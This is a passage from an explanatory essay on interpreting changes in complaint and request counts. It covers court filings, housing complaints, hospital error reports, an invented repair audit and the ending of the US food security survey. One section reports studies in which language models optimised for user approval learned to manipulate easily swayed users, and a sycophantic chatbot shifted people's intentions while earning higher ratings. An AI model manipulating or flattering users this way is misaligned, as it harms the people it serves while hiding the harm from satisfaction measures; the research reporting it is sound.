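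*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 such surges from 11 countries. In 60% of them the number of requests rose, and in 90% the requests became longer or more complex. Some German social courts, for example, attributed most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI. But Schmitz and colleagues included a surge only if an official or another credible source had already blamed AI for it, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. They acknowledge that their collection can't show how much of the rise AI caused.

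The best figures come from the American federal courts. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer averaged 11.3% before ChatGPT and 16.9% afterwards. It had hardly changed for years, then began to rise by about three percentage points a year. Cases filed without a lawyer rose by 55%, from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while cases filed by lawyers fell slightly. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found a similar change in trend. The share of cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, and by 2025 there were 62% more of these cases than in 2019.

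Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in the complaints themselves, in two categories of case where the increase was especially large. About 14% of the complaints that people wrote without a court form showed strong signs of AI. If the same were true of all cases without a lawyer, AI-written complaints would account for about two-fifths of the increase. AI's real share of the increase could be higher, because the test misses people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves. Something else may also have encouraged people to sue.

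These complaints cited more law than others, but judges dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the rest. Some of the new cases are probably weak, and others may be good cases that a chatbot argued badly. The plaintiffs were more likely to be suing for the first time, at least in Cohen-Sasson's data, which suggests that AI has brought in new people and not just helped habitual litigants file more.

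A carefully written request also used to show that the writer cared enough to spend time on it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for short jobs. Before language models, employers valued a well-tailored application about as much as a $26 discount, and programmers who wrote one were more likely to finish the job. Once AI writing was widespread, tailoring no longer predicted who would finish. On the same site, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the link between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% after the site introduced an AI writing tool. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories. A complaints office may likewise find that a long, well-argued letter no longer shows how much the problem matters to the sender.

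All this makes it risky to compare today's counts with those from before 2023. Suppose 1,000 people have a problem and 400 of them used to complain. Now 500 of them start using chatbots, and 300 of those complain. The other 500 have lost faith in the office, and only 100 of them complain. The office still receives 400 complaints, so a graph would show no change, although half of these people have become much more discouraged.

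Governments may then make asking harder again. They did so in 14 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers mostly put off people who are poorer or less comfortable with computers.

### Systems that change what people want

A service that is scored on silence can improve its score by solving more problems or by getting people to expect less. Suppose a customer expects service worth 8 out of 10, gets service worth 5, and complains whenever the gap is more than one point. Each month, the customer's expectation moves 30% of the way towards what they actually get. After n months, the gap is

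3 × 0.7ⁿ.

It falls to 2.1, then 1.5, then 1.03. In the fourth month it reaches 0.7 and the complaints stop, but the service is still worth 5.

An institution could suppress its customers' aspirations without anyone in it intending to. If its software tries out many replies and keeps those that draw the fewest objections, it may settle on telling customers that everyone waits six weeks.

Most of the research on this problem uses simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes change with what software chooses to show them online. They found that a system trained to keep users engaged over the long term had an incentive to shift their tastes. They proposed estimating how users' preferences would have changed without the system's influence, and penalising the system for shifting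 them much further than that. This worked in the simulation, but it is much harder to know what real people would otherwise have wanted.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify them and treated nearly everyone else normally, which an average satisfaction score would hardly reveal.

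Experiments with real people show that AI can change what they want to do and be rated more highly for it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became surer they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. But the experiment was short, and the flattery didn't make anyone expect less.

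There is less evidence from services in ordinary use, and it is less alarming. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers chronological Facebook and Instagram feeds instead of the usual ones. After three months, the volunteers had spent much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes had barely changed. The study wasn't about aspirations, and three months may be too short to change them.

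Researchers appear to have modelled how an automated service could lower people's aspirations, but not yet to have observed this in a service that people use. A company could look for it by randomly assigning half of its new customers to an AI agent and the other half to human staff. A year later, it could ask all of them to rate the same description of poor service, known as an anchoring vignette. If the customers with the AI agent complained less and also rated the vignette more leniently, the agent would probably have lowered their standards.

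## Reading a fall in requests: regulators' rules and a worked audit

Under paragraph 3.3 of the Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code*, which became statutory in April 2024, social landlords in England must not see a high number of complaints as a negative, because it can mean that the complaints process is easy to find and use. The code describes a low number as "potentially a sign that residents are unable to complain".

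This is a useful correction, but it doesn't distinguish a landlord with an open complaints process from one with leaking roofs, since both may receive 900 complaints a year. A more helpful rule in the Code requires landlords to also record and monitor service requests, which don't count as complaints. A board that sees both figures can check whether complaints fell only because staff classed more of them as service requests.

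The Housing Ombudsman's *Learning from* (2026) covers the first two years of checking that landlords follow the Code. Staff reviewed 364 complaints policies and made 5,904 recommendations. About 14% of the findings concerned what counts as a complaint and how easily residents can make one. Some landlords defined complaints too narrowly or didn't record every expression of dissatisfaction. One policy didn't make clear that residents could take a complaint to the second stage without giving a reason. The reviews started with landlords that had poor records on complaints, so these failings are probably less common elsewhere.

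*Complaints-handling rises since introduction of ombudsman's code, survey finds* (Hollander, 2026) reports that English landlords are handling more complaints since the Code came in. The rise could mean that residents now find it easier to complain, which would be a success, or that repairs have got worse, which would be a failure. The Housing Ombudsman, whose own caseload has grown by 500% since 2021-22, hopes that landlords who deal with the root causes of complaints will soon receive fewer of them. A landlord whose complaints fall will need some way to show that it dealt with those causes and that this is why they fell.

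### Complaints per dissatisfied customer

In *The Satisfied Customer*, Fornell (2018) goes further than the ombudsman and argues that companies should maximise complaints relative to the number of dissatisfied customers. Most dissatisfied customers leave without complaining, and losing them costs more than dealing with a complaint. Fornell adds that many companies instead set targets for fewer complaints or make it unpleasant to complain.

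The ratio is similar to the asking rate, but it is measured among dissatisfied customers instead of people with a need. If complaints fall while the ratio holds steady or rises, fewer customers are dissatisfied. If the ratio drops, a larger share of dissatisfied customers do not complain.

Liang's model of a firm that deliberately makes complaining harder doesn't necessarily contradict Fornell, because they consider different kinds of complaints. Liang's firm has promised to act on every complaint, including some that aren't worth the cost of a repair, while Fornell is thinking of complaints that help a firm keep a customer. Fornell's argument is much weaker for a social landlord, whose tenants often have nowhere else to go. If the landlord loses nothing when tenants give up, it has little financial reason to encourage complaints, which is a good argument for an ombudsman who requires it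 to.

To calculate the ratio, a company needs both its complaint count and a survey of how many customers are dissatisfied. The survey will miss customers who have come to expect bad service, so the ratio can be higher than the true asking rate.

### Error reports in hospitals

Hospitals have the same difficulty with reports of mistakes. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected well-led nursing teams to make fewer drug errors. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight hospital units and found more detected errors in the better-led ones. A second researcher, who observed the units without knowing their error rates, found that people talked more openly about mistakes in the units where more had been detected.

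Edmondson attributed this to nurses in the other units hiding errors for fear of blame. This is plausible, but the study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each one had really made, so a unit with many detected errors could have been open about errors, careless or both.

Larger studies support the link with openness more than the link with safety. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009) found that staff rated safety culture higher at English hospitals with more incident reports, but found no apparent relationship between reporting and death rates. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell and colleagues, 2015) also found no significant relationship with deaths or with patient satisfaction, though hospitals with more reports faced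 fewer legal claims per bed.

Death rates are a crude test, because most patients who die in hospital don't die from a mistake. Still, these findings mean that a high number of reports doesn't prove a hospital is safe. Hospitals need a separate count of errors, for example from doctors who review a random sample of patients' records. When the inspector general of the US health department compared reports with reviewers' findings in 2012, hospitals' reporting systems had picked up only about 14% of the harm that reviewers found.

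Because so little harm is reported, a modest change in reporting can hide a real change in safety. If harm fell by 20% while the share reported rose from 14% to 21%, the number of reports would rise by 20%. A newspaper could then accuse a hospital of getting worse even though it had become safer and more honest.

### An invented audit of repair requests

In this invented audit, a landlord has 5,000 homes, and repair requests fall from 800 one year to 480 the next. Inspectors visit every home at the start of both years and find 1,000 defects each time. For simplicity, each defect is in a different home and leads to at most one request, and tenants request no other repairs.

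In the first year, tenants reported 80% of the defects. At that rate, the second year's 480 requests would have meant only 600 defects, but the inspectors found 1,000. A fall in need therefore can't explain the drop in requests. Tenants left 520 defects unreported, compared with 200 the year before.

The inspections show this only if the defects were about as serious in both years, since a thousand cracked tiles will produce fewer requests than a thousand leaks. The landlord should also check whether some of the second year's defects were left over from the first. Tenants still waiting for a leak to be fixed might see no reason to ask again.

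Few landlords could afford to visit every home. If a landlord instead inspected a random sample of 500 homes each year and found 100 defects each time, the estimated change across all 5,000 homes would have a margin of error of roughly 250 defects. A sample of that size could rule out a fall from 1,000 to 600, but not a fall from 1,000 to 850.

The landlord next surveys the 520 households that didn't send in a request, and all of them answer.

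| Answer | Households | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected that nothing would be repaired | 260 | Discouragement |
| Used another route, such as the council | 104 | Channel switching |
| Said nothing was wrong | 156 | Unclear |

Adding the 104 to the 480 gives 584 households that asked somebody, so the asking rate was 58%. The landlord recorded 82% of those requests. Nobody in the survey said they had asked the landlord but were missing from the records, so a change in how the landlord recorded requests is unlikely.

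The survey explains why tenants were silent in the second year, but it only partly explains why requests fell. In the first year, 200 defects went unreported, so at most 200 tenants were discouraged then, and the number of discouraged tenants must have grown by at least 60 by the second year. The 156 tenants who said nothing was wrong might all have said the same a year earlier. Without a survey from the first year, the landlord can't claim that tenants have become used to worse homes.

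The landlord's response to the 260 silent tenants should depend on whether they are right to doubt that a request would lead to a repair. If the landlord fixed nearly all of the 480 defects that tenants reported, it should tell the silent tenants so. If it fixed only half, the silent tenants judged their chances fairly well, and the landlord needs to do more repairs before it encourages more requests.

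### The 156 tenants who said nothing was wrong

Some of these tenants may not have noticed the defect, such as damp behind a wardrobe. Some may have seen it without knowing that the landlord had to fix it. Others may have lived with damp for so long that they think all homes are damp, or may know their home is damp and not mind. A few may have been afraid to tell an interviewer the truth. The inspectors may also have been too strict. A second inspector could check this by visiting some of the homes without knowing what the first had found.

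The landlord could learn more by telling a random half of these tenants what repairs they are owed. These 78 tenants would each get a letter that describes the defect, explains that the repair is free and offers a choice of dates. The other 78 would get an ordinary letter about something else, and the full information two months later. The landlord should fix anything dangerous at once in both groups.

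The comparison group matters because a cold spell or a story in the local paper could prompt requests from anyone. If informed tenants tell neighbours in the comparison group, that group will ask more too, and the letter will look less effective than it was. Choosing whole blocks at random, instead of single homes, would reduce this problem but make the result less precise.

Suppose 39 of the informed tenants ask for a repair within two months, compared with 8 of the others. The letter has raised the share who ask by about 40 percentage points. If it had the same effect on all 156 tenants, about 62 of them would ask once they knew what they were owed. Because the groups are so small, the true number could be from about 42 to 82.

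The trial doesn't explain why the other tenants stayed silent, or fully explain why the 62 would ask. The table lists the evidence that would favour each main explanation, including results from aspiration tests that researchers have used elsewhere.

| Explanation | Results that would favour it | What else could produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Many tenants ask soon after the letter and say they hadn't known about the defect or the landlord's duty | The letter also raised what they thought they could expect |
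| Suppression | Few ask after the letter, but many do after spending time in a repaired home | They distrusted the letter until they saw a finished repair |
| Real indifference | They describe the defect accurately and turn down an easy repair, even after living without the defect | They dread the disruption or expect the rent to go up |

Ignorance and suppression overlap most. A letter telling people they are owed a repair informs them, but it may also change what they think a tenant can reasonably expect. The landlord could try two versions, one that only describes the defect and one that adds that neighbours have had theirs fixed. But that would split 156 people into three groups of 52, and a difference of nearly 20 percentage points between two of the groups could be due to chance. A landlord with 50,000 homes would have a better chance of distinguishing ignorance from suppression.

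Suppression and indifference are also hard to separate because people dislike losing what they have. A tenant who never minded an old kitchen may still refuse to give up a new one. "I wouldn't go back" is therefore weaker evidence of a suppressed need than it sounds, and the comparison with tenants who have always had well-kept homes is more important.

The landlord can act without settling all this. Excluding the 104 who went elsewhere, between 260 and 416 tenants want a repair they haven't asked for. Adding the 62 from the trial to the lower figure gives a best estimate of about 320.

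### The end of the US food security report

The audit would have failed at the first step without the inspections. The US government ended a comparable measure for food aid in 2025, just before the number of recipients fell sharply.

From 1995, an annual survey asked Americans whether they could afford enough food. About 40,000 households answered it each year, according to the Food Research & Action Center's *Federal Food Security Data Collection*. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) used the answers to estimate how many households were food insecure, meaning they had trouble at some point in the year providing enough food for all their members. The final report, *Household Food Security in the United States in 2024* (Rabbitt, Reed-Jones and colleagues, 2025), put the share at 13.7%, or 18.3 million households.

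On 20 September 2025, USDA (2025) announced that it would end the reports, calling them "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous" and accusing them of fearmongering. It described the study as a Clinton administration creation meant to support expanding food aid, and promised to use "more timely and accurate data sets" where necessary. Fortune (2025) reported that officials also called the report "rife with inaccuracies". McConnell confirms in *Food Insecurity Remained High in 2024, Administration Ends Data Collection* that USDA then cancelled the survey due that December, so there are no figures for 2025.

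Critics dispute nearly all of these reasons. *The Last U.S. Hunger Data*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, traces the survey to a 1990 law that members of both parties sponsored and the first President Bush signed. It also points out that the report reflected well on Donald Trump's first term, when food insecurity stayed at 10.5% in 2020 despite the pandemic. To dispute the claim that the survey is redundant, CSIS compares it with a Census Bureau survey that has a single question on whether people had enough to eat. USDA's survey had up to 18 questions and a response rate of 74% in 2023, while at most 10% of people answered the Census Bureau's question.

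USDA also argued that food insecurity had remained "virtually unchanged" although spending on food aid rose by more than 87% between 2019 and 2023. Food insecurity actually rose from 10.5% of households to 13.5% over those years. Soaring food prices and the end of pandemic relief could help explain the increase even if the aid works. USDA's argument is about the aid and doesn't show that the survey was inaccurate.

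The criticism that the survey was subjective has more merit, because people who have always eaten poorly may think their meals are balanced. But most of the questions were about the quantity of food, and someone who skips meals for lack of money is likely to know it, even if they are used to it.

Enrolment in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, fell from 41.4 million people in August 2025 to 35.8 million a year later, according to *SNAP Enrollment Drops 5.6 Million as Work Rules Take Hold* (Henderson, 2026). A law that Trump signed in July 2025 had extended SNAP's work requirement to people aged 55 to 64 and removed exemptions for veterans and homeless people, among others. People subject to the requirement can receive benefits for only three months in any three years unless they work, train or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month.

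Enrolment counts people who receive aid, so it can fall because fewer people need help, fewer apply or renew, or states turn more of them away. A USDA spokesperson suggested that people "might move to employment, become disinterested in participating", or have another change in their household. ABC News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026) quotes Rachel Sheffield of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who thought it would be a step forward if people were leaving because they had found work. Tia Fields, a policy analyst in Louisiana, mostly saw people lose their benefits over paperwork.

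Enrolment had begun to fall before the law, from a peak of 43.3 million in October 2024, so the law can't explain all of the decline. But the differences between states make it unlikely that people simply lost interest. States introduced the rules at different speeds, and overall enrolment fell by 55% in Arizona in the year to April 2026, while in Wisconsin it rose by 13% in the year to August. Arizona's agency was struggling to keep up with the changes. The enrolment figures don't show how many of the people who left still needed help, because people could lose aid under the new rules while still short of food.

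The administration's defenders can fairly reply that lower enrolment doesn't prove more hunger. USDA has said that SNAP figures don't directly measure food insecurity, according to To Vima's *Trump Cuts Food Survey, Raising Hunger Data Concerns*. USDA is right, and this is the best reason for having kept the survey. If the survey had shown food insecurity holding steady among poorer households while enrolment fell, the hopeful explanation would have looked much stronger.

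In the survey, food insecurity was 0.9 percentage points higher in 2024 than in 2022, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a change affecting more than a million households. The survey alone also couldn't have shown whether any increase came from the new rules or from higher food prices.

Other surveys will fill part of the gap. Williams and Pastoor note that several federal surveys use USDA's questions, and Maine passed a law in March 2026 to run its own survey every year. Parke Wilde, a food economist at Tufts University, expects that relevant statistics will still exist but "won't be as good". Matthew Rabbitt, who used to work on the survey at USDA, says the remaining surveys don't collect comparable information about children. Democrats in Congress have introduced bills to bring the federal survey back. Even if the bills pass, a new survey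 could hardly recover the missing year, because respondents would have to remember whether they skipped meals in 2025.
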